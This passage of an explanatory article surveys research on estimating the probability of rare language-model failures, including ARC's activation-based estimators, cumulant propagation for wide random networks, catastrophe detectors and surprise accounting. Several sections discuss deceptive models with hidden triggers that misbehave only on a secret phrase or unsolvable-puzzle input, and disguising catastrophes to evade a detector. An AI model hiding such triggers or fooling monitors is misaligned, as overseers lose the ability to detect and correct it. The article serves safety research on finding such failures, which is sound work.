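The losses also varied widely between distributions, which the averages don't show. On the letter-and-word prompts with the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55, while QLD's was 2.39, hardly better than the constant's 2.50. On Spanish words, QLD beat MHIS at every model size. But it beat both importance sampling methods in only one of the 24 pairings of distribution and model, Spanish words with the one-layer model.

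QLD can use the same 65,536 samples for every target token, while the importance sampling methods need a separate run for each. (MHIS also exceeded that number by half, to let its walks settle.) QLD would therefore need much less compute to monitor many possible outputs. But when Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved for a while and then levelled off, still behind importance sampling. They attribute this to the assumption that a and b are independent, since more samples should eventually have fixed the other possible cause, an uneven split between the two parts.

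Matolcsi calls the paper a negative result for ARC's agenda because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline, but he adds that these first experiments were not conclusive. That seems right, and QLD was also a limited test of those ideas. It uses only the activations at the end of the network and ignores how the earlier layers produced them. It also gets its distributions from a sample, so it is not the purely deductive estimate ARC wants. Hilton says ARC hopes to make much more use of the intermediate layers.

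### When nobody can find a trigger

ARC continues to work on alternatives to importance sampling because importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, which is sometimes infeasible. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. Finding an input that produces a particular output is infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as zero. But because the outputs look random, 2⁻²⁵⁶ is a sensible estimate for any given one.

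This shows that search can fail where estimation succeeds, but it is an unusually easy case for estimation because we already know that the function behaves like a random one. For a hidden trigger in a trained model, someone would first have to find the relevant structure. Hilton imagines an estimator that finds three neurons, each responding to a different detail of a document, and determines that the model misbehaves if all three are active. If each is active on one in 1,000 randomised documents, the estimator can presume independence and put the probability at 10⁻⁹ without needing a document that activates all three.

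However, the three neurons might not be independent. If a single convincing detail activated all of them, the true probability could be closer to one in 1,000. Methods that carry a description of the activations from layer to layer, such as covariance propagation, can miss such links. In an example that ARC credits to Thomas Read, one layer computes h(x), a yes-no function complicated enough to look random, and passes on both x and h(x). The next layer computes h(x) again and checks that the two results agree, which they always do. But a simple description of the activations can't express how h(x) depends on x, so the estimator treats the two results as separate coin flips and gives a 50% chance of agreement. With 20 such checks on unrelated functions, it would estimate the probability that they all pass as about one in a million, when the true probability is 1.

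ARC proposes to solve this by modelling all the layers together, so that the estimator can detect when two of them do the same calculation. But if the estimator allows only activations that some real input could produce, it can't give a small probability to a trigger that may or may not exist. If it allows impossible combinations of activations, a model that checks its own activations for consistency will make the estimate badly wrong. ARC therefore suspects that estimates may have to come from summary statistics that don't correspond to any complete probability distribution.

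### Training against the estimate

The usual way to reduce rare failures is adversarial training. Testers look for inputs that make the model fail, and developers train the model on those inputs until it stops failing. This does not fix failures that the testers cannot find.

Low probability estimation suggests a more general way to train against rare failures. If the estimated probability of a failure is a smooth function of the model's weights, developers can adjust the weights to reduce it, as they would with a loss. Doing this with importance sampling amounts to adversarial training, because the estimate comes from inputs that cause the failure. Activation extrapolation can give an estimate above zero even when nobody has found such an input, so developers can use it to train against failures that no one has seen.

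Training could also exploit the estimator's mistakes. QLD's estimate might fall because a and b had become more strongly related, even though the failure was still as common as before. Wu and Hilton did not train any models this way, so their results don't show how serious this problem would be.

### What a catastrophe detector has to do

It is harder to check whether a plan would cause a disaster than whether the top token is "tree". *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* assumes a catastrophe detector, a program C that flags a model's proposed action if the action would cause large-scale harm. C must have a reasonable chance of catching every kind of catastrophe, and it must be possible to build a useful model whose actions C almost never flags.

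ARC admits it does not know how to build one. Its default approach is to use a weaker AI system that people trust and give it advantages over the model it checks. The weaker system could take more time, question the model about each part of its plan, run experiments, and flag anything it did not understand.

Such a detector doesn't have to be reliable. Even if it recognised disguised catastrophes only occasionally, a deceptive model would have a higher estimated probability of setting it off than a harmless one. The comparison fails if there are catastrophes that the detector can never recognise and the model can identify them. It also fails if harmless actions set off the detector more often than a deceptive model's disguised catastrophes do. In that case the two kinds of model can't be told apart, however good the estimator is.

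A commenter in *Do you think that catastrophe detectors will be large neural networks?*, a discussion of ARC's proposal, points out that if developers train against the estimate, the detector C must be as robust as the estimator, since training could find harmful actions that C misses. The commenter also doubts that methods designed for a single pass through a network would work on a detector that writes out its reasoning, because picking tokens one at a time is a much less smooth operation. ARC thinks it is more likely to fail at estimation than at specifying a catastrophe, and has given the detector less attention. It hopes that mechanistic anomaly detection will eventually distinguish an action that looks harmless because it is harmless from one that the model chose because it looks harmless.

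Even with a good detector and a good estimator, testers would still have to choose the input distribution D. The estimate applies only to D, and a deceptive model might misbehave only on an input that no tester could include, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that nobody has solved yet.

### Forecasting from samples

A different approach looks for a trend in the model's behaviour without examining its internals. When a model samples its tokens at random, each query has some probability of producing a bad answer, even if it hasn't produced one yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this probability for a small set of queries and forecast how high it will be for the riskiest query in a much larger set.

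To do this they convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻³. The exponent's size falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the method assumes the same proportional fall with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast would be 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 0.6%, for the riskiest query in 10,000, and 2% for the riskiest in 100,000.

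They tested this on Claude models, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. For the probability of giving one particular harmful answer, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, so some of the others must have been very far off. Only 34% of the method's forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

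These forecasts cover whole classes of behaviour in much larger models than Wu and Hilton's. But they assume that future queries come from the same distribution, and they were tested at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample. They also assume that the riskiest queries so far help predict riskier ones. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a secret phrase, all other queries could have low scores, and the line through the top ten would not predict the misbehaviour.

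### Rare answers to a single query

Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful answer because repeated sampling took a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the compute needed by using importance sampling. They keep the query fixed and estimate how often the model will give any answer that another model judges harmful.

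They first showed why a single answer is a poor test, by putting 313 harmful questions, with no jailbreaks, to five chat models. When Llama-3.1-8B picked its most likely token at each step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When 10,000 answers were sampled at random for each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Some of the answers counted as harmful could be the judge's mistakes. Even if every answer were safe, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the questions. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge wrongly flagged safe answers less often than this, at least for Olmo.

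To find harmful answers faster, Angell and colleagues sample from an unsafe version of the model, which they make by adding to the activations a direction that reduces the tendency to refuse. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. They keep the two models similar so that these weights don't become extreme. The resulting estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

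The method also gave estimates too small for that comparison to check. 10,000 brute-force samples give little information about probabilities below 10⁻⁴, and the comparison left out questions for which the samples included no harmful answer. For one question to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹², but for the same question in different words it was 1.5 × 10⁻³. Rewording often changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude, so a tiny probability for one version of a question is little evidence that other versions are safe.

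Other work from 2026 also relies on making the rare output more common. Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, get their unsafe model by changing the weights instead of the activations. They explain that a perfect guide for the search is out of reach because it would require the probability of the event after every token, and its value before the first token would already be the probability they want to estimate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes the field as at an early stage, with several versions of the problem in use. These methods suit developers who already know roughly how to make a model misbehave, but they help less with a trigger that nobody can find, which is why ARC wanted an alternative to search.

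AISI lists developing new methods for Wu and Hilton's benchmarks as an open problem. ARC has turned to simpler networks with random weights. These networks have no learned structure to find, and ARC's researchers can sometimes prove how accurate an estimate will be.

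## Estimating the outputs of random networks without sampling

In 2025 ARC settled on one target for its estimators, to do at least as well as random sampling. It has since met this target for wide, not too deep networks with random weights. These networks compute nothing useful, but ARC can estimate their average output from the weights alone, more accurately than sampling can with the same amount of computation.

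### The matching sampling principle

ARC's *Competing with sampling* states the target as a conjecture about any type of network M with weights θ. The network receives a context c and a random input x, and the task is to estimate its average output over x for a given c. The conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, is that each type of network has an estimator G, and each setting of the weights has an explanation π, such that for every tolerance ε:

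- G takes no longer than a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- G's squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output. This is the error that 1/ε² random samples would give.
- The length of π is at most a constant multiple of the number of weights.
- G is mechanistic.

If ε = 0.01, for example, G can take roughly as long as 10,000 runs and must be as accurate as an average over 10,000 random inputs. The explanation can be in a formal language that no person could follow, since only G has to process it.

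Without the context c, the conjecture would be trivial, because π could state the network's average output and G could copy it. But π is fixed before c is drawn, and if c has 100 bits, a short π can't list the answers for all 2¹⁰⁰ possible contexts. G only has to be accurate on average over contexts, because c might encode an arbitrary program, and π can't explain a program chosen after π was written.

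ARC uses an example to explain why an estimator that never extrapolates from samples should keep up with one that does. In it, a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 for 49% of inputs, when a simple estimate predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. A gap that large is too unlikely to be an accident, so the circuit's structure must account for it. Perhaps different parts of the circuit reuse the same bits and so are not independent. π can include such links, and G can use them to correct its estimate without running the circuit.

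Alternatively, the output might depend only on the first ten bits and happen to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 settings. Then π identifies the bits that matter, and G checks their settings. If G has time to check only 512, it counts half of the rest as giving 1. Its typical error is then about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for 512 random samples. Because the gain can be this small, ARC asks only that an estimator match sampling in general. It hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on networks with a lot of structure.

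The potential gain is largest for rare events. As in Hilton's example of three neurons, suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, here with a probability of one in a million each. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find this, but about three million are enough to estimate the three conditions separately. (Sampling the conditions is not itself mechanistic, so this shows only what knowledge of structure is worth.)

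Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that, if the principle holds, it should be possible to estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of each network's strategy. They call the principle a bold conjecture, and nobody has come close to testing it on anything like chess.

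### What "mechanistic" means

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it means roughly what Christiano and colleagues meant by "deductive".

Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, and G then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. As with the square roots, G isn't allowed to extrapolate, so it should return 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0001 when n = 20. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, but G can't return 1 until someone supplies it.

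Winer, of ARC, extends the ban on extrapolation to every part of the calculation. An estimator may not treat two neurons as correlated just because they were correlated on 100 samples, even if the samples came from a mechanistic model of an earlier layer. Randomness may still be used to select what to examine.

Winer's example is the share of numbers below 2³⁰ with an even number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if its count is even and −1 if it is odd, and the goal is to estimate the average score. If the scores of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers add up to −40, sampling gives −40/1,000 = −0.04. A mechanistic estimator based on the presumption that the scores are unrelated and average 0 gives −40/2³⁰, which is practically 0. The true average is very close to 0, so the mechanistic estimate is much better here. Winer admits that such an estimator could do terribly if its presumptions were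 wrong, and that someone would then have to supply an argument to correct it.

The boundary between sampling and other methods is unclear in practice. For some networks, Wu and colleagues needed averages of smooth functions over a Gaussian, which they calculated by evaluating each function at 100 fixed points and taking a weighted sum. They concede that this is arguably a form of sampling. While one of its conditions is undefined, the matching sampling principle can hardly provide the formal definition of mechanistic interpretability that the summary of Hilton's talk suggests it could. The conditions on time and error are precise, and researchers can check them for any particular method.

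### Random half-spaces

ARC's first success was with the geometric problem of finding how likely a random direction in n-dimensional space is to be within 90 degrees of all of k other random directions. For k = 2, the probability is 1/4 if the two directions are at right angles and 1/3 if they are 60 degrees apart. The general problem is equivalent to finding the probability that a single layer of ReLU neurons outputs all zeros.

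ARC's algorithm represents the condition "within 90 degrees of the first direction" by a polynomial, multiplies it by the condition for the second direction, and replaces the product with the best polynomial approximation of limited degree. It repeats the last two steps until it has included all k directions, then calculates the average of the final polynomial exactly. The obvious way to find each polynomial takes time proportional to 1/ε⁴, which is too slow to compete with sampling. Much of the work went into reducing this to roughly 1/ε². ARC says it has adapted the method to a random version of a standard logic problem and to the permanents of random matrices of +1s and −1s.

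The directions serve as the context c here. There are no other parameters, so π has nothing to explain. The same is true of the networks with random weights that ARC studied next. Both results test whether an estimator can match sampling, but not whether an explanation can help it do so.

### Cumulants

Wilson Wu and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are networks without attention. Each of the L hidden layers multiplies a list of n numbers by an n × n matrix of weights and applies ReLU to each result. A final matrix produces n outputs. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs are independent standard Gaussians.

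The task is to find the average output of one particular network over random inputs. Averaging over networks as well would give 0, because positive and negative weights are equally likely. For a particular network with one hidden layer, an output's average is typically about 0.8 above or below zero, and working out its sign requires using the network's weights.

Their method, cumulant propagation, comes from Christiano and colleagues' 2022 paper, and extends the covariance propagation described earlier to more detailed statistics. The first cumulant of a variable is its mean, and the cumulant of two variables is their covariance. The cumulant of three variables, κ(X, Y, Z), is the part of the average of XYZ that the means and covariances don't account for:

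average of XYZ = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z)

Higher orders follow the same pattern, with one term for each way of dividing the variables into groups. The third cumulant of a single variable, κ(X, X, X), is positive if its distribution has a longer tail on the right. All cumulants from the third onwards are zero for a Gaussian, so these higher cumulants measure how far a distribution is from being Gaussian.

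The algorithm carries all cumulants up to a chosen order K from layer to layer. With K = 1 it carries only the means, and K = 2 adds the covariances. At the end it returns the means of the outputs.

Multiplying by weights requires no approximation. If Z = 2X − Y and X and Y are independent, the third cumulant of Z is 2³ times that of X, minus that of Y. In general, each new cumulant of order r is a sum of old cumulants of order r, each multiplied by r weights. But this takes a lot of computation, since 256 neurons have nearly three million different third cumulants, and updating all cumulants of order r for n neurons takes about n^(r+1) operations.

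### One hidden layer, then two

With one hidden layer, the means are enough for an exact answer. Each neuron's input is a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, so it is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance equal to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is about 2, so the standard deviation is about 1.41 and the neuron's average output is 1.41 × 0.399 ≈ 0.56. At width 256 the sum varies a little between neurons, and most of them average between 0.51 and 0.61. The algorithm calculates each average from the actual weights and multiplies the vector of averages by the last matrix.

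Errors first appear in the second hidden layer, because its inputs are sums of ReLU outputs. Those outputs are never negative, so they are not Gaussian. Suppose a second-layer neuron computes ReLU(A − B), where A and B are the outputs of two first-layer neurons with independent standard Gaussian inputs. The difference A − B has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.826. If this difference were Gaussian, the neuron's average output would be 0.826 × 0.399 = 0.329. The true average is 0.282, so the Gaussian estimate is 17% too high.

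A sum of independent variables gets closer to Gaussian as more are added. If the neuron added 128 such outputs and subtracted another 128, the Gaussian estimate would be only about 0.04% too high. Cumulant propagation therefore works best on wide networks. Real first-layer neurons share the same inputs, so they are slightly correlated and the errors are more complicated, but the errors still shrink as the network gets wider.

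### Hermite expansions

To use the higher cumulants, the algorithm replaces ReLU with a polynomial, since the average of a polynomial depends only on cumulants. It builds the polynomial from Hermite polynomials, which begin

He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1, He₃ = z³ − 3z, He₄ = z⁴ − 6z² + 3

For an input with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expansion of ReLU is

ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5 He₁ + 0.199 He₂ + 0 × He₃ − 0.0166 He₄ + …

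Truncating this series at any degree gives the polynomial of that degree with the smallest mean squared error for a Gaussian input. The first three terms give almost exactly 2 at z = 2, and 0.20 instead of 0 at z = 0. They are far off at z = 4, but a Gaussian input is rarely that large.

If z is Gaussian, every Hermite polynomial averages to 0 and only the constant 0.399 remains. If z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 but some other distribution, He₃ averages to its third cumulant and He₄ to its fourth. In the example of A − B, the third cumulant is 0 by symmetry, and the fourth is 1.20 after rescaling to a standard deviation of 1. The corrected estimate is

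0.826 × (0.399 − 0.0166 × 1.20) = 0.313

This removes about a third of the error, and later terms account for the rest. In a wide network, the fourth cumulant is much smaller, and the terms after it are even smaller.

The algorithm also needs new cumulants for groups of neurons. Wu and colleagues derive a general formula for these, which combines the Hermite coefficients of each neuron's ReLU with the old cumulants that link the neurons. For two standard Gaussian inputs with correlation c, it gives the covariance of the ReLU outputs as

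0.25c + 0.080c² + 0.007c⁴ + …

### Why repeated neurons need special care

At width 256, two neurons in the first layer typically have a correlation of about ±0.06. The first term of this series is then within about 2% of the correct covariance, and it gets closer as the width grows.

But the formula must also give each neuron's variance, its covariance with itself. In this case, c is 1, and the first term gives 0.25 instead of the correct 0.341. This 27% error is the same at any width. The same problem affects every higher cumulant in which a neuron appears more than once.

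Wu and colleagues avoid this by also expanding powers of ReLU. For instance, the variance is the average of ReLU² minus the square of the average of ReLU, and both can be calculated exactly for a Gaussian input. Similar calculations give the higher cumulants in which neurons are repeated. When K is odd, the algorithm also keeps one extra number that summarises the repeated cumulants of the next order. For K = 1, this is the average variance of the neurons in a layer.

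When Wu and colleagues removed these details, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider, and the method did worse than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that the researchers discovered the details only because their goal was to beat sampling.

### The two theorems

Sampling reaches a mean squared error of about ε² with 1/ε² inputs. Each input takes about n² operations, so the total is n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove two results about cumulant propagation as n grows:

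1. It reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², which matches sampling.
2. If ε² is no larger than order 1/n², a modified version does so in time of order n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n.

Both results fix the number of layers and average over random weights. They require ε to shrink no faster than some power of 1/n, because otherwise no fixed K would be enough. They also assume a polynomial activation function, which excludes ReLU. Wu and colleagues think more work would extend the proofs to other functions, but the theorems do not yet cover the networks in their main experiments.

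The two results follow from how error and running time depend on K. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error of order 1/n^K and takes time of order n^(K+1). If the tolerance ε² is 1/n², K = 2 is enough, and the algorithm takes time of order n³, while sampling takes n⁴. If the tolerance is slightly smaller, the algorithm needs K = 3 and takes time of order n⁴, so it is no longer faster than sampling. Because the first theorem covers every tolerance, it guarantees only that the algorithm matches sampling.

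The modified version restores the advantage by storing the cumulants more compactly. Wu and colleagues show that the n^K cumulants of order K can be rebuilt from about n^(K−1) numbers when K is at least 3, and that the algorithm can work with those numbers throughout. This "factorized" version gives the same estimates in less time. At width 256 with four hidden layers and K = 3, the largest term in its operation count is about a fifth of the original's. But its running time grows with the square of the depth, so it is slower than the original in a deep enough network.

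### Results at width 256

The theorems don't give a minimum width, so Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and with 2 to 12 hidden layers. They estimated the true averages from 2³⁴ samples (about 17 billion), far more than any tested method could use within its compute budget. They compared methods by squared error at a given number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as multiplying two numbers. The table describes the factorized versions at width 256.

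| Hidden layers | Compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse once K reaches 4 |

For networks with four layers, the best versions beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. Wu and colleagues also tried quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling does. It was at most about ten times better than ordinary sampling, so the use of a naive baseline does not explain most of the advantage. Results were similar for two other activation functions, GELU and tanh.

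The error fell roughly as 1/n^K with width n, as the analysis predicted. The method did badly in narrow networks, where raising K could make the estimate worse. It also became less accurate with depth, whereas sampling is no less accurate in a deep network than in a shallow one. In the deeper networks, the measured squared error grew roughly as L^K with the number of layers L, so at K = 4, doubling the number of layers would multiply it by about 16.

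The comparison also depends on counting FLOPs. When measured by running time, the method still won with two hidden layers, but it generally did less well relative to sampling, and ARC says it often lost. Wu and colleagues attribute this to slow code for operations that make up a small share of the FLOPs. Their counts also leave out redundant calculations that their program performs but an efficient one would avoid. They have not written a more efficient program, which might well close the gap.

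### Rare events in random networks

ARC is more interested in rare outputs than in the average output, so Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in their four-layer networks with a threshold function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the input is above 3.

Higher cumulants matter much more for tail probabilities than for averages. Suppose an input has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a third cumulant of 0.1. To a first approximation, the third cumulant has no effect on the average ReLU output, but it raises the probability that the input exceeds 3 from 0.00135 to about 0.00194, an increase of 44%.

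The comparison used the factorized algorithm with K = 3 and a comparable sampling budget of N = 5,695 inputs. When the true probability is well below 1/N (about 1 in 5,700), sampling is worse than always guessing zero. For example, if the true probability is one in a million, about one sampling run in 176 finds a single example and gives an estimate about 176 times the true value. These overestimates make the average squared error much larger than it would be from guessing zero.

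Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, which is around two in a million. It was more accurate than every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N. Below that, no method was much better than guessing zero. The second-best method estimated the first three cumulants of the last inputs from samples, and the third-best fitted a Gaussian to those inputs, much like the Gaussian Logit Difference method that Wu and Hilton tried on transformers. So the third cumulant helped, and calculating it from the weights was more accurate than estimating it from samples.

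Wu and colleagues did not compare their method with importance sampling, which beat the methods based on activations in the transformer experiments. With Gaussian inputs and a smooth path from the input to the threshold, a search for inputs that exceed the threshold might do very well. The test shows a large advantage over ordinary sampling, but it doesn't show whether the method would reverse the earlier result by beating importance sampling.

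### Training on the estimate

Wu and Hilton had not trained any models against their estimates, but Wu and colleagues did try this. They trained a small "student" network to imitate a random "teacher", a procedure called distillation. Both networks had four hidden layers, with a width of 16 for the teacher and 8 for the student. The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs A and B, which depends only on means, variances and a covariance:

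average of (A − B)² = (mean of A − mean of B)² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The researchers estimated these quantities by treating the two networks as one wider network that receives the same input twice, and applying covariance propagation to it. Each training step adjusted the student's weights to reduce the estimated loss, without running either network on an input. They call this mechanistic distillation. For comparison, they trained another student in the ordinary way on batches of 36 random inputs, which took about as much computation per step. They trained both students for 256 steps.

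Mechanistic distillation worked, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient. Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the method has good guarantees only for random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as it learns. Second, the mechanistic estimate of the loss has no noise, but any bias in it can push the student the same way at every step. Ordinary training estimates the loss from random batches, and the noise in those estimates differs at each step and tends to cancel out.

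The networks were also tiny, because imitating a much wider random teacher is a hard learning problem. Cumulant propagation works least well in narrow networks. The experiment shows that training on such an estimate is possible. ARC is interested in this kind of training because it might prevent rare failures, but the experiment did not include a rare failure, so it did not test this.

### The problem of depth

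Wu and colleagues don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on networks of fixed width as the tolerance shrinks to zero. ARC is confident that its methods can be improved, and has organised an open contest with the company AIcrowd to do so. Entrants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and must estimate the networks' average outputs within a limit on FLOPs. They may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expects the best possible method to be mechanistic.

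So far the contest has not supported this. Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The entrant jamesrahenry describes these methods in *predicting a network without running*. Some ran the network on 66,048 inputs spread as evenly as possible over a sphere. Others first identified the neurons that were almost always on or almost always off, then focused their computation on the uncertain ones. Such methods combine the two approaches, since they sample but also use the network's internals.

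According to jamesrahenry, one team tested how much the purely analytic approach could improve by replacing every approximation in the standard formulas with the true value, which they could calculate for their own test networks. Even this would have placed only about fifth. Two other teams found by trial and error that multiplying the analytic estimate by about 0.992 made it roughly three times better, and nobody has been able to derive the number. That suggests a systematic error that the present theory doesn't account for.

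He also found that ordinary sampling overtook the analytic approach at about 24 layers in networks of width 64, but had still not overtaken it at 48 layers in networks of width 1,024. At the size used in Phase 1, the two were almost equal. These are one entrant's unofficial measurements, and AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries when it opened Phase 2. But they fit Wu and colleagues' finding that width helps the analytic approach and depth hurts it.

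For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower, with 1,024 neurons and 16 layers, to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. It still expects depth to be a challenge. Submissions close on 17 October 2026.

Even if the analytic approach clearly outperformed sampling, the result would apply only to networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights before training changes them. Cumulant propagation starts from a Gaussian and tracks the simplest departures from it, but training can enlarge particular higher cumulants that the algorithm would normally ignore.

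## Whether trained networks can be explained in the same way

Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because their weights are unrelated to one another, so the details it ignores mostly cancel out. Training selects weights for their combined effect, so in a trained network those details may no longer cancel out.

Suppose an estimator predicts the average output of each of 10,000 neurons, each estimate is 0.001 too high or too low, and the next layer adds up these outputs with weights of +1 or −1. If the signs of the weights are independent of the errors, the total error is typically about 0.1. If every sign matches its error, the total is 10. Training does not use the estimator's errors, but the signs could still correlate with them, because the network may do its task using the same relations between neurons that the estimator ignores.

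Low-order statistics can fail to reveal such relations. For example, if nine neurons output +1 or −1 like independent coin flips, and a tenth outputs their product, then any nine of the ten are independent. Every cumulant that links different neurons is therefore zero up to order nine, yet the product of all ten is always 1. A trained network might depend on a combination like this, though a random one hardly ever would.

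Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can still match any other method if it also receives the history of training, or of whatever process selected the weights. The evidence so far comes from very small networks.

### Proving how accurate a small transformer is

One way to avoid relying on cancellation is to prove a bound. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to output the largest of K numbers. These transformers had attention but not the small neural networks that usually follow it. The researchers proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy, with some proofs using more knowledge of how the models work than others.

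A proof that checks every input gives the exact accuracy but is very long. With 64 possible numbers and K = 4, it would have to check about 16.8 million sequences. Proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. Knowing the mechanism helps in finding proofs between these extremes. If a model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof can cover many sequences at once. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the paper, describes how the best available bound gets looser as the proof gets shorter.

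Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a model better makes shorter proofs possible. They also suggest grading an interpretation by how tight a bound it supports, since a mistaken account of the mechanism should give a loose one. This would usefully supplement the test of whether a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, which several incompatible circuits may pass.

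The main obstacle was "compounding structureless errors". Suppose the mechanism in the proof gives the correct answer a lead of 5 logits over its rival, and 20 incidental interactions elsewhere in the network can each change the lead by 0.5 either way. The proof has to allow for all 20 reducing the lead at once, by a total of 10, so it can't guarantee a correct answer. If the interactions are unrelated, their combined effect has a standard deviation of only about 2.2, and the model will be right almost 99% of the time.

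For this reason, ARC considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. It points out that even mathematicians often cannot prove a *lack* of structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although everyone would estimate that they are. A draft by Gabriel Wu explains the same kind of transformer heuristically. It follows one of the paper's proofs but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the draft's estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are.

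That comparison slightly favours the heuristic method, because a proven bound comes with a guarantee and the estimate doesn't. The estimate also depends on the leftover errors being unrelated. Training might make them related, though in this model they were apparently unrelated enough. The model was a toy, however, and Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into it. They could do little to shorten the part of the proof about how a number that the model attends to affects its output. They too suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of the typical case.

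### Surprise accounting

A proof has two scores, its length and the tightness of its bound, with no common unit. ARC proposed scoring heuristic explanations in bits, where an event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p), so a coin landing heads counts as one bit:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first term counts the chance facts in the explanation, such as a gate being of one type when it might have been another. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is, given the explanation.

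ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Both halves of the circuit process the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
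| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Every AND in one half is also an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so its surprise is 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing that an OR gate combines the circuit's two halves reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE to 0.781. Checking this pattern takes 15 bits and reduces the total surprise by 15.1, so it is hardly worth including by itself. Combined with the pattern of AND and OR gates, however, it shows that one half is the exact negation of the other, so one half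 is always TRUE and the circuit always outputs TRUE.

There is no reason to expect a better explanation, because ARC built the circuit by choosing one half at random and negating it. In general, ARC counts a model as fully understood when the total surprise is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. By this standard, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

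For a trained network, nobody can directly determine the amount of optimisation, as ARC could here. The number of bits in the weights gives only an upper limit on that amount. Counting the surprise of an explanation also requires deciding what else each part of the network might have been. In practice, ARC mostly uses a simpler standard, comparing an estimate's squared error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation.

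### AlgZoo

In January 2026 ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks that anyone can try to explain. It contains transformers and recurrent neural networks (RNNs) with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on four families of algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent by far the most time on RNNs that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

An RNN reads one number at a time and reuses the same weights at each step:

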